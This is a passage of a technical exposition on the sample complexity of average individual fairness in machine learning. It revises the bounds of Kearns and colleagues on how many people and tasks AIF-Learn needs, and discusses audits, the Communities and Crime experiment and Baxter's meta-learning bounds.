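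The derivation also shows that the factor 1/α² comes more from the slack than from the tolerance used for people in the table. If the ramp instead rises from 3α to 3α + w, the fairness term becomes of order d/(w²β²). Choosing a small w gives new people nearly the same guarantee as the people in the table, and it requires sampling more people but no change to the α that AIF-Learn uses.

### Averages and worst cases

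The ramp argument works because the fairness condition depends on an average. Bartlett and Mendelson also prove a bound for any yes-or-no function of several classifiers' outputs, but that bound adds the complexities instead of averaging them.

Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, bound the richness of the class formed by combining k functions, one from each of k classes. They measure richness by the fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical functions that counts only differences larger than a chosen margin. If each class has dimension at most d, the combined class has dimension of order at most d·k·log²(d·k), whether the combination is a maximum, a median or a mean. For maxima of linear functions with a constant term, in a space of d dimensions, they show that the fat-shattering dimension is exactly of order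 d·k·log k.

The general bound is much too large for a mean of many classifiers' errors at a fixed margin, because the Rademacher argument gives a bound that does not depend on k. But a guarantee about each person's worst task would involve a maximum instead of a mean, and any proof based on uniform convergence probably could not avoid a factor of about m.

The direct count can still give a smaller bound than the ramp if a learner uses a single classifier for each task, without mixing. There are then only about (2n)^(d·m) combinations, so short lists are not needed. Ignoring logarithms, the resulting bound is of order m·d/β², which is smaller than d/(α²β²) when m is below 1/α² (400 for α = 0.05). AIF-Learn outputs a mixture, so this bound does not apply to it.

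### False positive rates

Kearns and colleagues state the same bound on n, including the factor m, for their false positive version. The ramp argument needs a correction for this version, because if a person's correct label is negative on a share ρ of the m tasks, a single classifier has an influence of 1/(ρm) on that person's false positive rate, instead of 1/m. If the influences vary from person to person, the complexity depends on their squares, which multiplies d by the average of 1/ρ over the population.

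For a person who should be refused on one task in ten, 1/ρ is 10. A person's false positive rate is defined only if they have at least one negative label among the m tasks, so 1/ρ is at most m. The corrected bound is therefore no worse than the original in its dependence on m, and it is much better when most people have many negative labels.

### Accuracy for new people

The theorem also guarantees an error close to OPT, which is easier to prove because overall error is linear in the mixtures. A union bound over the tasks shows that a sample of order (d·log n + log(m/δ))/ε² is enough to estimate the error of every classifier in H on every task to within ε, so m appears only inside a logarithm. The learner needs only the average error over the tasks, so the Rademacher argument removes this logarithm and gives (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

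To complete the proof, Kearns and colleagues compare the learned mapping with the optimal mapping, which attains OPT. The optimal mapping does not depend on the sampled people, so by Hoeffding's inequality its error on the table is close to its true error. The optimal mapping also satisfies the constraints on the table, so by the in-sample theorem the learned mapping's error on the table is at most 2ν higher. By uniform convergence, the learned mapping's true error is close to its error on the table.

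Reaching ε = αβ, to match the O(αβ) term in the theorem, takes a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/(α²β²), so at that size the whole theorem holds without the factor m. This sample size divides log(1/δ) by α², which the fairness part alone does not require. But the error bound already includes O(ν), so there is little reason to estimate errors much more precisely than ν. With α = β = ν = 0.05, αβ is 0.0025, a twentieth of ν. If ε = ν suffices, accuracy requires only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ν² people, and the fairness requirement can be met separately.

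### Using the fact that nobody in the table is left out

The bounds so far assume that the share of people outside the tolerance must be estimated to within β, which requires a number of people that grows as 1/β². But in the table this share is zero. The situation resembles realizable learning, where the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The argument with s pairs can use this. Every sampled person is within 4α of γ̂ under the pairs. If more than β/2 of the population were outside 4α for some particular set of pairs, the chance that a sample of n people contained none of them would be at most (1 − β/2)^n, which is less than exp(−βn/2). The two-sample argument extends this to all the combinations, and the sample needed for fairness becomes of order

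n ≈ (d + log m) / (α²β),

again leaving out logarithms of n, T and 1/δ. One factor of 1/β has gone.

The improved rate helps most when β is small. In the earlier example of a 2% minority, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.002 multiplied the bound on n by 625. With the improved rate, it multiplies the fairness requirement by only 25. However, the improved rate places a stricter condition on the training result, because every person in the table must be within 3α of γ̂. A heuristic learner may not achieve this. If a noticeable share of the sample is outside that range, the argument for the improved rate no longer applies, but the ramp bound still does once that share is added to its right-hand side.

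### How many people are necessary?

All these results are upper bounds on the number of people needed. Fairness alone can be guaranteed without sampling anyone, since deciding by coin flip satisfies it, so any lower bound must come from requiring accuracy, either alone or together with fairness.

Accuracy alone forces n to grow with d. With one task and α = 0.5, the fairness constraint disappears and the problem becomes ordinary agnostic learning. Pabbaraju restates lower bounds under which, for some distributions, coming within ε of the lowest possible error requires a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Those bounds allow people with identical features to have different labels, whereas a task here gives each x a single label. The bounds still apply because x may include features that the classifiers in H ignore.

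The lower bound does not include m, β or a small α. Kearns and colleagues do not give a matching lower bound for learners that must be both fair and accurate, so it remains open whether they need roughly d/(α²β) people.

The example with "approve only a" gives a little evidence about α. With fewer than 1/(2α) people, the sampled people's error rates differ from everyone else's by more than 2α. Some γ is then within 3α of every sampled person's error rate and more than 5α from everyone else's, so uniform convergence fails even with the theorem's slack. But this limits only proofs that cover every possible mixture. A learner that avoids such mixtures could still succeed, and in this example "approve nobody" is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair.

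Experiments also suggest that far fewer people can be enough. Kearns and colleagues trained AIF-Learn on 200 neighbourhoods and 50 tasks, a sample too small for their theorem to guarantee anything, and tested it on 200 other neighbourhoods with the same tasks. Error and unfairness were higher than in training, but the results were far from trivial, and the models kept the same order in the trade-off between the two. The experiment used only one training size, so it does not show how the number of people needed changes with the number of tasks.

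## The number of tasks

A hospital might keep samples from a panel of 1,000 patients and adopt new diagnostic tests over the years. The fairness guarantee only has to cover these patients, but their error rates should stay equal on tests that nobody has developed yet. The number of sampled tasks, m, must therefore be large enough for error rates on those tasks to predict error rates on new tasks drawn from Q.

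Kearns and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

m ≥ Õ( log(n)·log(n/δ) / (ν⁴α⁴) ).

With probability at least 1 − 6δ over the tasks, the mapping then satisfies (4α, 0)-AIF for the n people. Because β is 0, every one of them has an error rate over new tasks within 4α of γ̂. The average error is at most OPT + O(ν), where OPT is the benchmark for these n people and the whole distribution Q.

The bound depends on the number of people only through logarithms. The fourth powers of α and ν affect it far more, since halving both α and ν multiplies the bound by 256.

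### Why the VC dimension does not appear

The mapping receives the correct labels of all n people on a new task before it chooses a classifier, so it doesn't have to predict unseen labels, which is the reason a rich class usually needs more data. If H shatters the n people, the mapping makes no mistakes on any new task, even with no training tasks.

AIF-Learn uses the training tasks only to set weights on the people. Once the weights are fixed, each task f produces a classifier, which either misjudges a given patient (1) or doesn't (0). The patient's error rate is the average of these values over independent tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality applies however complex H is. The same argument applied to the lender that bought its classifier from another firm, with borrowers in place of tasks.

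### Fresh batches

AIF-Learn computes its weights from the tasks, but the weights of round t depend only on batches 1 to t − 1. Given those weights, the tasks in batch t are still independent draws from Q, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. A union bound over n people and T rounds extends the accuracy guarantee to all nT estimates at once, and the number of tasks needed in each batch grows only logarithmically with nT.

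The estimates have to be very accurate because the auditor's multipliers can add up to B, which is about 1/α. An error of s in the measured rates can therefore add B·s to the auditor's regret, and keeping this near ν requires s to be about να. With α = ν = 0.05, each batch must measure every person's error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The exponent 4 is the product of two requirements:

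- The number of rounds is of order log(n)/(ν²α²).
- The number of tasks per round is of order log(nT/δ)/(ν²α²).

For 1,000 people and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give 28 million rounds of 10.7 million tasks each, or about 300 trillion tasks.

A person's final error rate is the average over the rounds, so it also differs by at most να between the table and new tasks. Everyone in the table is within 3α of γ̂, so they are within (3 + ν)α on new tasks. The theorem rounds this up to 4α. In the example, the tolerance grows from 15 percentage points to 15.25, and the theorem's rounded bound is 20.

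One step of the proof needs repair. To connect the table with Q, Kearns and colleagues treat batch t as a random draw from Q and also from the table. Given the weights of round t, the batch is a random draw from Q but not from the table, because the table includes the earlier batches that determined those weights. By the last round, those earlier batches make up almost the entire table, and the rule may perform differently on tasks that determined its weights. The guarantee on the table relies on the same step, though anyone can check that guarantee by computing the n error rates. For new tasks, the proof can be repaired by arguing directly about Q, without the table, as shown below.

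### Reusing every task in every round

The auditor could instead measure violations on all m tasks in every round. The weights would then depend on every task, so the proof would need uniform convergence over all the weights the auditor might choose. There are infinitely many such weights, but we can count the different classifiers they produce.

On a given task, the learner compares labellings of the n people by the total weight of their mistakes. Which of two labellings wins depends on the side of a hyperplane on which the weight vector lies, in a space of n dimensions. H produces at most (en/d)^d labellings, so each task contributes at most (en/d)^(2d)/2 hyperplanes, one for each pair. K hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most (eK/n)^n regions, and all weight vectors within a region lead to the same labellings on all m tasks. Taking the logarithm of this count and applying the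 union bound gives

m ≈ n·(d·log n + log m)/α².

The number of tasks, m, now grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, n, and again depends on the VC dimension, d. This is incompatible with the published requirement that n be at least about m·d/(α²β²), because together they would require n to be at least n·d²/(α⁴β²), which is larger than n. Fresh batches avoid the conflict because m then grows only with the logarithm of n.

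The ramp argument removes the conflict by showing that n does not have to grow with m. With d = 21 and α = β = 0.05, the sample it calls for is about 3.4 million people, ignoring constants. For that sample, reusing every task takes about 750 billion tasks, also ignoring constants, while fresh batches take about 800 trillion. Even if the missing constants made the reuse figure ten times larger, reuse would need about a hundred times fewer tasks. Under the published analysis, fresh batches would need fewer tasks than reuse only with samples of hundreds of millions of people.

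### How far is the bound from 1/α²?

For a rule fixed in advance, estimating one person's error rate to within α takes on the order of 1/α² tasks. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that means 738 tasks for one person, or 2,120 to cover 1,000 people simultaneously. The theorem's 300 trillion is more than 100 billion times the latter number. Measuring to within να instead of α accounts for a factor of about 5,000, including constants, and using a separate batch for each round accounts for the remaining factor of 28 million.

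Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to reuse data when earlier results determine later questions. Its basic unit is the statistical query, a request for the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1. AIF-Learn makes n such queries in each round, one for each person's error rate. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls this pattern "r-round adaptive", because the queries within a round don't depend on one another. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) notes that about log(k)/τ² samples are enough to answer k queries to within τ if all of them are fixed in advance.

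The main tool for adaptive queries is differential privacy. The analyst computes every answer from the same data but adds a little random noise, so that no single data point has much influence on later queries. According to *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), the sample then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of adaptive analyses, whereas with data splitting it must grow in proportion to that number. The noise is essential, because Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an adversary can make any deterministic method fail after roughly as many queries as there are data points.

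Reusing data under differential privacy has already reduced the sample size needed in fair learning. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presents an algorithm that makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in many groups at once. If every update uses fresh data, the required sample size grows as 1/α⁴, where α is the calibration tolerance. Reusing the data privately reduces the exponent from 4 to 2.5.

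AIF-Learn makes about 28 billion queries in the example, and the square root of that is about 170,000. Answering all the queries to within να = 0.0025 would take about 27 billion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 10,000 times fewer than with fresh batches. But the constants are large. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* reports that even its improved bounds beat simple splitting only for extremely large samples. The number of tasks would also grow with √n instead of log n.

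Any method that must answer arbitrary adaptive queries accurately needs some growth of this kind. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* cites a lower bound of order min(√k, √log|U|)/τ, where U is the set of possible data points. When the people are fixed, a task is one of 2^n labellings, so √log|U| is of order √n. The bound applies when each query can depend on every earlier answer. AIF-Learn's queries come in rounds, and the number of rounds grows only with log n, so it can use fresh batches of tasks to answer all the queries accurately without needing a number of tasks that grows with √n.

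### One task per round

The guarantee depends only on averages over the rounds, so estimation errors in individual rounds can cancel out. Each batch can therefore shrink to a single task. A person's measured error rate in a round is then 0 or 1, which is a very poor estimate, but its expected value given the earlier tasks is exactly the person's error rate over Q under that round's weights. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, in which each deviation has mean zero given everything before it.

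With one task per round, the sampling term in the auditor's regret becomes at most

2B·√( ln((2n + 1)/δ) / (2T) ),

because all T tasks now contribute to the same averages. Keeping it below ν/2 requires T ≥ 8B²·ln((2n + 1)/δ)/ν², or 16 million rounds in the example. AIF-Learn already runs for 28 million rounds, so 28 million tasks are enough in place of 300 trillion. In general, the requirement falls to

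m ≈ log(n/δ)/(ν²α²).

The rest of the proof works for Q as it did for the table. The weighted problem separates by task, so the learner's rule in each round is the best response on every task in Q, including those it has never seen. The average of the rules is therefore an approximate equilibrium for Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, everyone is within 3α of γ̂ on new tasks and the error is within 2ν of OPT. This argument does not use the table, so it avoids the flawed step. The constraints can also use a tolerance of α instead of 2α, because the benchmark mapping satisfies them exactly over Q. This brings everyone within 2α of γ̂.

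This version seems to be unpublished for average individual fairness, but its components are standard. *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm* (2008) covers similar games in which the players see only unbiased, noisy estimates. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the same inequality for an algorithm that processes one fresh sample per round and averages its predictors. If ε is the permitted calibration error, the exponent of 1/ε in the sample complexity of that problem fell from 7 in the original algorithm to 3, which the paper proves is optimal. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) also reaches exponent 3, with an algorithm that, like AIF-Learn, accesses H only through an oracle.

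The main remaining excess over 1/α² is the factor 1/ν². It arises because the proof controls error to within ν while using multipliers as large as 1/α. Kearns and colleagues give no lower bound on m, so a better algorithm might avoid this factor.

Even 28 million diagnostic tests would be impractical, but a hospital needs far fewer to check a finished mapping. Because the mapping is already fixed, 2,120 held-out tasks are enough to measure all 1,000 patients' error rates to within five percentage points. If the rates are unequal, the hospital has to train again and check the new mapping on new tasks.

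Kearns and colleagues tested their models on 25 new tasks for the same 200 neighbourhoods used in training. As with new neighbourhoods, error and unfairness rose, but the models kept the same order along the trade-off between the two. Some of the added unfairness may be noise. If 200 people all had a true error rate of 30%, and errors were independent across people and tasks, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates measured on 25 tasks would average nearly 50 percentage points. Randomised classifiers reduce this noise, but 25 tasks are still too few to measure individual error rates well.

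### False positive rates

For false positive rates, the bound of Kearns and colleagues becomes

m ≥ Õ( log(n)·log(n/δ) / (ρ²ν⁴α⁴) ),

where ρ is the smallest probability, among the n people, that a random task gives the person a negative label. A person's false positive rate is the probability of a wrongful approval divided by the probability of a negative label. Dividing by ρ also magnifies the sampling error by 1/ρ, and Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a factor of 1/ρ² in the number of tasks.

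Suppose a student qualifies at 95% of schools, so that ρ = 0.05. The bound then grows by a factor of 400, from 300 trillion tasks to 120 quadrillion. For a rule fixed in advance, estimating her false positive rate to within 0.05 takes 738 schools that should refuse her. A random sample must include 14,760 schools to contain that many on average, an increase by a factor of only 1/ρ, or 20. As with the weighted violations of small groups, an inequality that uses the variance should remove most of the excess, reducing the factor in the batch size to about 1/ρ. In a table of only 50 tasks, there is a 7.7% chance that the student has no negative labels, which leaves her rate undefined.

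Because ρ is a minimum, one such student raises the number of tasks required for everyone. Dropping her from the constraints may be reasonable, since few schools could wrongly admit her. For false negative rates, however, a student who qualifies at only 5% of schools sets the requirement. Dropping that student would remove their protection against wrongful rejection by the few schools where they qualify.

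### Correlated tasks and tasks that people choose

The theorem assumes that tasks are independent draws from Q. Suppose 738 schools belong to 82 districts of nine schools each, and all schools in a district apply the same standard. The sample then contains only 82 independent tasks, and the margin of error for one student's rate under a fixed rule rises from 5 percentage points to 15.

Such clusters also affect the fresh batches. If AIF-Learn assigns schools to batches at random, schools from the same district end up in different rounds, so a supposedly new task may be a copy of one that has already influenced the weights. Keeping each district within a single batch solves this problem when the clusters are known and independent of one another. More general dependence is harder to handle, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) says much less is known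 about adaptive analysis when the data are correlated. The tasks in the neighbourhood experiment were probably correlated too, since they were columns of one census data set.

When people choose their own tasks, sampling more tasks may not help. Suppose a student has an error rate of 10% over all schools but applies to only a fifth of them. Her error rate at those schools could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Both rates are population averages, so this range doesn't shrink as m grows. If the learner instead averages each person's errors over only the tasks that person faces, the share of tasks faced takes the place of ρ, and the smallest share among all people determines how many tasks the guarantee needs.

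## Meeting both requirements at once

In school admissions, a student who was not in the training data may apply to schools that were not in it either, so her guarantee has to cover new people and new tasks together. Kearns and colleagues prove such a guarantee by imposing both of their earlier conditions at once. Up to constants and smaller terms, n must be at least m·d/(α²β²), and m must be at least log(n)·log(n/δ)/(ν⁴α⁴).

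With probability at least 1 − 12δ over the draw of people and tasks, the mapping then satisfies (6α, 2β)-AIF for P and Q. This means that at least a 1 − 2β fraction of the population has an error rate over new tasks within 6α of γ̂. The overall error is at most OPT + O(ν) + O(αβ), where OPT is now the benchmark for all of P and Q.

### An imaginary second sample

The two earlier theorems do not prove this result on their own. The theorem about people shows that all but a share β of the population have error rates within 5α of γ̂, but only on the m tasks in the table. The theorem about tasks shows that the n sampled people's error rates in the table are close to their error rates over Q. It does not extend to the whole population because it relies on a union bound over people, which is useless when the population is infinite.

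The proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample of n people from P who play no part in training. Including them doubles the number of people in the union bound, which barely changes the logarithm of that number. So everyone in the second sample probably has an error rate in the table within α of their rate over Q. This would be very unlikely if the two rates differed by more than α for more than a share β of the population. With β = 0.1 and n = 200, the chance that the second sample would miss all such people is less than one in a billion. At most a share β of the population can therefore have rates that differ this much. Combining this with the theorem about people widens the tolerance from 5α to 6α and the excluded share from β to 2β.

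This proof compares the table with Q, so it contains the same step that needs repair in the theorem about tasks. The ramp argument avoids that step and makes the second sample unnecessary. A person's error rate over Q averages over all possible tasks instead of m of them, but the complexity of an average is still at most the average of the complexities. The complexity of these error rates is therefore at most R(H), even if Q contains infinitely many tasks. The version of AIF-Learn that uses one task per round keeps every sampled person's error rate over Q within 2α of γ̂. A ramp that rises from 0 at 2α to 1 at 4α then extends this guarantee to new people.

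The result is (4α, β)-AIF for new people and new tasks, with a failure probability of at most 2δ for the fairness part, once

n ≈ d/(α²β²) + log(1/δ)/β² and m ≈ log(n/δ)/(ν²α²).

This revised version also seems to be unpublished.

### Why the two conditions are compatible

In the published theorem, more tasks require more people, and more people require more tasks. Both conditions can hold at once because the required number of people, n, grows linearly with the number of tasks, m, while the required m grows only with the square of log n, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Multiplying the number of people by 1,000 adds only about 7 to its natural logarithm. Kearns and colleagues point out that both conditions can therefore hold with sample sizes that are polynomial in the parameters of the problem. In the revised version, a researcher can choose n first and then calculate m.

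### The bounds in numbers

Take α = β = ν = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and d = 21, the VC dimension of linear classifiers with 20 features. To start the calculation, put n = 200 into the logarithms. The bound on the auditor's multipliers is then B = 1.2/0.1 = 12, and

- the number of rounds is 16·12²·1.2²·ln(401)/0.1² ≈ 2.0 million,
- each batch needs 2·12²·ln(2·200·T/0.05)/0.1² ≈ 680,000 tasks, and
- the total is m ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² tasks.

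The published condition on the number of people, without its constants and logarithms, gives 21·m/(0.1²·0.1²), or about 3 × 10¹⁷ people, which is more than 30 million times the world's population. The revised condition gives about 210,000.

These figures used n = 200 in the logarithms, which is far too small. Using 3 × 10¹⁷ instead raises m to 24 trillion, which raises n to 5 × 10¹⁸. After a few more repetitions, the numbers converge to about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ people and 27 trillion tasks, because m depends on n only through logarithms. With 210,000 people, the revised version needs 4.3 million rounds, and therefore 4.3 million tasks.

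Even with the published numbers, the guarantee ensures very little fairness. With α = 0.1, the tolerance 6α is 60 percentage points, so if γ̂ is anywhere between 40% and 60%, every possible error rate satisfies the condition. The guarantee may also exclude 20% of people, and its stated probability, 1 − 12δ, is only 40%. Dividing δ by 12 raises that probability to 95% and requires only about 11% more tasks.

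A narrower tolerance requires many more people and tasks. For 6α to be 10 percentage points, α must be 1/60. With n = 200 in the logarithms again, the published conditions then require about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tasks and 10²² people. The revised version reaches a 10-point tolerance at α = 1/40, which requires about 3.4 million people (ignoring constants) and 64 million tasks.

A reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues objected that even α = 0.25 and ν = 0.5 would require thousands of tasks. This was an underestimate, because the factor 1/(α⁴ν⁴) alone is 4,096, and the proof's constants and logarithms raise the requirement to about 560 million tasks for 200 people at δ = 0.05. At α = 0.25, the permitted distance from γ̂ for those people is 4α = 1, so even that many tasks would not guarantee anything about fairness.

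The next table gives the factor by which each requirement grows when one parameter is halved, ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms. The number of labels is n·m.

| Halved parameter | Tasks, published | People, published | Labels, published | Tasks, revised | People, revised | Labels, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (fairness tolerance) | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| β (share left out) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
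| ν (optimisation tolerance) | 16 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the published version, α affects the number of people, n, both directly and through the number of tasks, m. The tolerance ν has no direct effect on the leading term for n, but halving it multiplies n by 16 because it multiplies m by 16. The revised version removes this link between m and n. The number of people then determines how many are left out, the number of tasks determines how much accuracy is lost, and a tighter α requires more of both.

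### Should a fixed budget go to people or to tasks?

Someone has to supply a label for every entry in the table of people and tasks. At the starting figures above, the published conditions require about 4 × 10²⁹ labels. The revised conditions require about 900 billion, one for each of 210,000 people on each of 4.3 million tasks.

In a table of 200 people and 50 tasks, one more person costs 50 labels and one more task costs 200. But increasing either number by 10% costs the same 1,000 labels, so the useful comparison is between equal percentage increases. Solving the revised conditions for β and ν, and leaving out constants, gives

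β ≈ √(d/n)/α and ν ≈ √(log(n/δ)/m)/α.

Multiplying them gives

β·ν ≈ √( d·log(n/δ) / (n·m) ) / α².

For a given α, the number of labels n·m therefore nearly determines the product β·ν. A school system that uses four times as many students and a quarter as many tasks halves the share of students left out, but roughly doubles the loss of accuracy.

The published condition implies that β is of order √(m·d/n)/α, so doubling the number of tasks for the same people would worsen the guarantee on the excluded share by about 41%. A hospital relying on this condition might turn down free extra test results, which it has no reason to do under the revised condition.

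Each task that arrives after training also needs a label for every person in the table. This is a reason to keep n low when thousands of new tasks are expected, even if labels for the original table are easy to get.

### Budgets for an audit

Checking a finished mapping takes far fewer labels than training one with a guarantee. If their error rates are known, 185 people are enough to estimate, with 95% confidence, the share of the population whose error rates fall outside the tolerance to within 10 percentage points. Measuring all 185 error rates to within 10 points takes 446 tasks, again with 95% confidence. The audit needs a label for each person on each task, or about 82,500 labels.

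For an audit of this kind, having too few tasks is a worse problem than having too few people. Random variation makes measured error rates look more unequal than they are, and averaging over more people does not remove this effect. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that when performance is compared across many groups, many common summary measures exaggerate the disparities if the groups are small, and can indicate a disparity where there is none. In an audit of average individual fairness, each person is equivalent to a group with one observation per task.

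Suppose that everyone has a true error rate of 30% and that errors on different tasks are independent. On 25 tasks, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points around 30%. If an auditor instead measured a standard deviation of 12 points, subtracting the noise variance would leave a true standard deviation of about 8. Testing ten times as many people would make the 12-point estimate more precise but would not reduce it. Testing each person on 100 tasks would halve the standard deviation of the noise.

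Research on human ratings has found that the best design similarly depends on the quantity being measured. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulated data to study how to compare two models against human judgements when the total number of ratings is limited. Adding ratings per item helped more than adding items when the metric was mean absolute error, but the reverse was true for a metric called Wins. An audit of individual error rates resembles the first case, because it requires an accurate measurement for each person. An audit of the overall error rate doesn't, so it can often do better with more people and fewer tasks each, particularly when people differ more than tasks do.

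The best combination of people and tasks can also depend on the price of each. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) considers survey researchers who can spend extra money on more respondents or on more measures of the same outcome. It sets a separate price for each and looks for the combination that minimises the variance of the estimate. It warns that more measures are worth buying only if they are valid and reliable. For average individual fairness, a new task must also differ from the tasks already in the table.

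A related question in machine learning is how to divide labels among tasks when a model has to learn new tasks quickly. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, found that a fixed budget has a single best trade-off between the number of tasks and the number of labels per task. When some tasks are harder than others, the best allocation can be uneven. AIF-Learn can't use an uneven allocation because it needs every person's label on every task.

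### The experiment on US communities

Kearns and colleagues tested AIF-Learn on far less data than any of these bounds require. They used *Communities and Crime* (2009), a public data set from the University of California, Irvine, that combines 1990 US census figures with police and crime statistics. They turned 50 columns into yes-or-no labels, one column for each training task, and used 20 other columns as features. The "people" were 200 neighbourhoods, so the training table held 10,000 labels. They repeated the training with different fairness tolerances.

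Each tolerance produced a model with its own average error and unfairness, and together these models trace a trade-off curve. On the training data, tightening the tolerance brought the individual error rates closer together but raised the average error. Mixing the most accurate model with random guesses also makes error rates more equal, but it greatly increases the average error. Replacing half of the predictions with random guesses halves the gap between any two neighbourhoods but moves the average error halfway to 50%. On the training data, AIF-Learn did better than such mixtures, both on average and for individual neighbourhoods.

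The researchers drew a third test curve for new neighbourhoods on new tasks, in addition to those for 200 new neighbourhoods and for 25 new tasks. Like the other two, it showed more error and unfairness than in training, but the models kept the same order along the trade-off. Someone choosing among the models could therefore use the training curve to rank them, but not to predict how fair each one would be.

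Kearns and colleagues call their own bounds vacuous for samples of this size, and the revised bounds are vacuous too. With 200 people, d = 21 and α = 0.1, the main term in the bound on the excluded share is √(21/200)/0.1, or about 3.2, but a share cannot exceed 1. Even ignoring constants, bringing that term below 1 takes more than 2,100 people, and the whole data set has only 1,994 communities. The bound for ordinary accuracy is little better, with a margin of √(21/200), or about 32 percentage points, so the weakness is partly due to VC bounds in general.

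### How much the results support

The paper originally reported only training results. The reviewer who objected to the number of tasks also objected that training results cannot test a claim about generalisation. Kearns and colleagues responded by adding the test curves and wrote that the gap in error was much smaller than their theory predicted. The reviewer replied that the gap was still significant, noted a fairness violation above 0.5, and asked whether some individuals did worse than random guessing. If the violation is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates, at least one measured error rate was above 0.5, which is worse than random guessing, because the lowest rate cannot be below zero.

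Measuring error rates on only 25 new tasks introduces noise that could account for much of such a gap. Noise cannot explain the increase for new neighbourhoods on the training tasks, because those 50 tasks are fixed and each neighbourhood's error rate on them is known exactly. Part of the fairness achieved in training therefore did not carry over to new neighbourhoods. However, the distance between the extremes is a severe measure, because a single neighbourhood can determine it, while average individual fairness allows a share β of exceptions. Reporting the share of neighbourhoods outside each tolerance would have tested the definition more directly.

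Training for fairness also reduced accuracy. According to the reviewer, the fairest model in the original experiments had an error rate of almost 40% for every individual. If people were harmed only when their error rate exceeded 30%, the unconstrained model would have been among the best. The comparison with random guesses shows that AIF-Learn achieved equality with a smaller loss of accuracy than guessing, but it doesn't show that equality justified the loss.

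Fairness results from small samples can also be unstable. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained classifiers to predict occupations and measured the gaps between their results for men and women. With 10,000 or 20,000 training records, some gaps changed direction from one sample to another, partly because few people counted towards them. At the smallest training size, the classifier labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons.

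The communities data would allow a more informative experiment. Its 1,994 rows could be split into nine separate training samples of 200 communities, with 194 left for testing, which would show how much the results vary by chance. Training on 10 tasks and then on 50, with several numbers of communities each time, would show whether more tasks make it harder to be fair to new people. Testing many more tasks is impossible because the tasks and the features must both come from the data set's 122 predictive columns.

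The columns are also a poor substitute for independent draws from Q. Four of them give the share of residents who immigrated within the past 3, 5, 8 and 10 years, so a held-out task can nearly duplicate a training task. According to UCI, the creators selected columns with a plausible connection to crime, so it is unclear what wider population of tasks they represent. The rows are not a random sample of American communities either, because the creators left out places with unreliable crime figures, many of them in the Midwest.

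Requiring a complete table can be restrictive. In this data set, many of the police statistics are missing for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities, mainly because the police survey covered only a sample of the smaller departments. A researcher who wanted to use those statistics as tasks would have to drop 84% of the communities or guess the missing labels.

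## When tasks share structure, more tasks can mean fewer people per task

In average individual fairness, every task gets its own classifier from H. A lender that works in 50 countries would learn 50 separate scorecards, and records from Kenya would not improve the scorecard for Peru. But default may depend in every country on how stable an applicant's income is and how large their debts are. If so, the lender could use the records from all 50 countries to learn how to calculate these two summaries from an applicant's file. It would need each country's own records only to learn how much weight to give each summary there.

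A representation is a rule that turns raw features into a few summaries. Learning one from many tasks, so that future tasks need less data, is a form of learning-to-learn, or meta-learning. The tasks are again independent draws from an unknown distribution Q, called the meta-distribution in this literature. Each task is now a distribution over people and their labels, instead of a labelling of one common population. The learner gets data on n people from each of m tasks, or m·n in total, and nobody has to appear in more than one task.

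### Baxter's trade-off

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how many people each task needs when the tasks share a representation. In his main example, a neural network computes k features from the raw data, using W adjustable weights that all tasks have in common. Each task then combines the k features with k + 1 weights of its own. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the average error over the m tasks is within ε of its sample value if each task has

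n ≈ (k + 1 + W/m) / ε²

people. This amounts to counting weights. The tasks together have W + m·(k + 1) weights to learn, and the total number of people, m·n, has to grow in proportion.

With k = 10 and W = 10,000, a single task needs 10,011/ε² people, while 100 tasks need 111/ε² each and 10,000 tasks need 12/ε² each. The number per task cannot fall below 11/ε², because each task's weights have to be learned from that task's own people, however well the shared features are known. The total across all tasks still rises, from 10,011/ε² people for one task to 120,000/ε² for 10,000 tasks.

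Baxter also proves a lower bound for networks built from yes-or-no units. With fewer people per task than the formula gives, up to constants and logarithms, every algorithm fails on some set of m tasks. The lower bound is needed to show that the saving is real, because an upper bound can fall with m just because the bound for a single task is loose. The saving is large when W is much larger than k, as when nobody knows which features matter but a few would be enough. If the right features are already known, W is zero and extra tasks do not help.

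Baxter shows that a number of training tasks of order W/ε² is enough for the learned features to work on new tasks as well. In the example with ε = 0.05, that is 4 million tasks. He has no matching lower bound and suspects that fewer tasks would be enough. In one of his experiments, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand feature weights.

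Baxter's guarantee covers the average error across new tasks, so some of them may still have high error. If the best classifiers built on the learned features have an average error of 5%, as many as one new task in ten could have an error of 50%.

### How few people per task?

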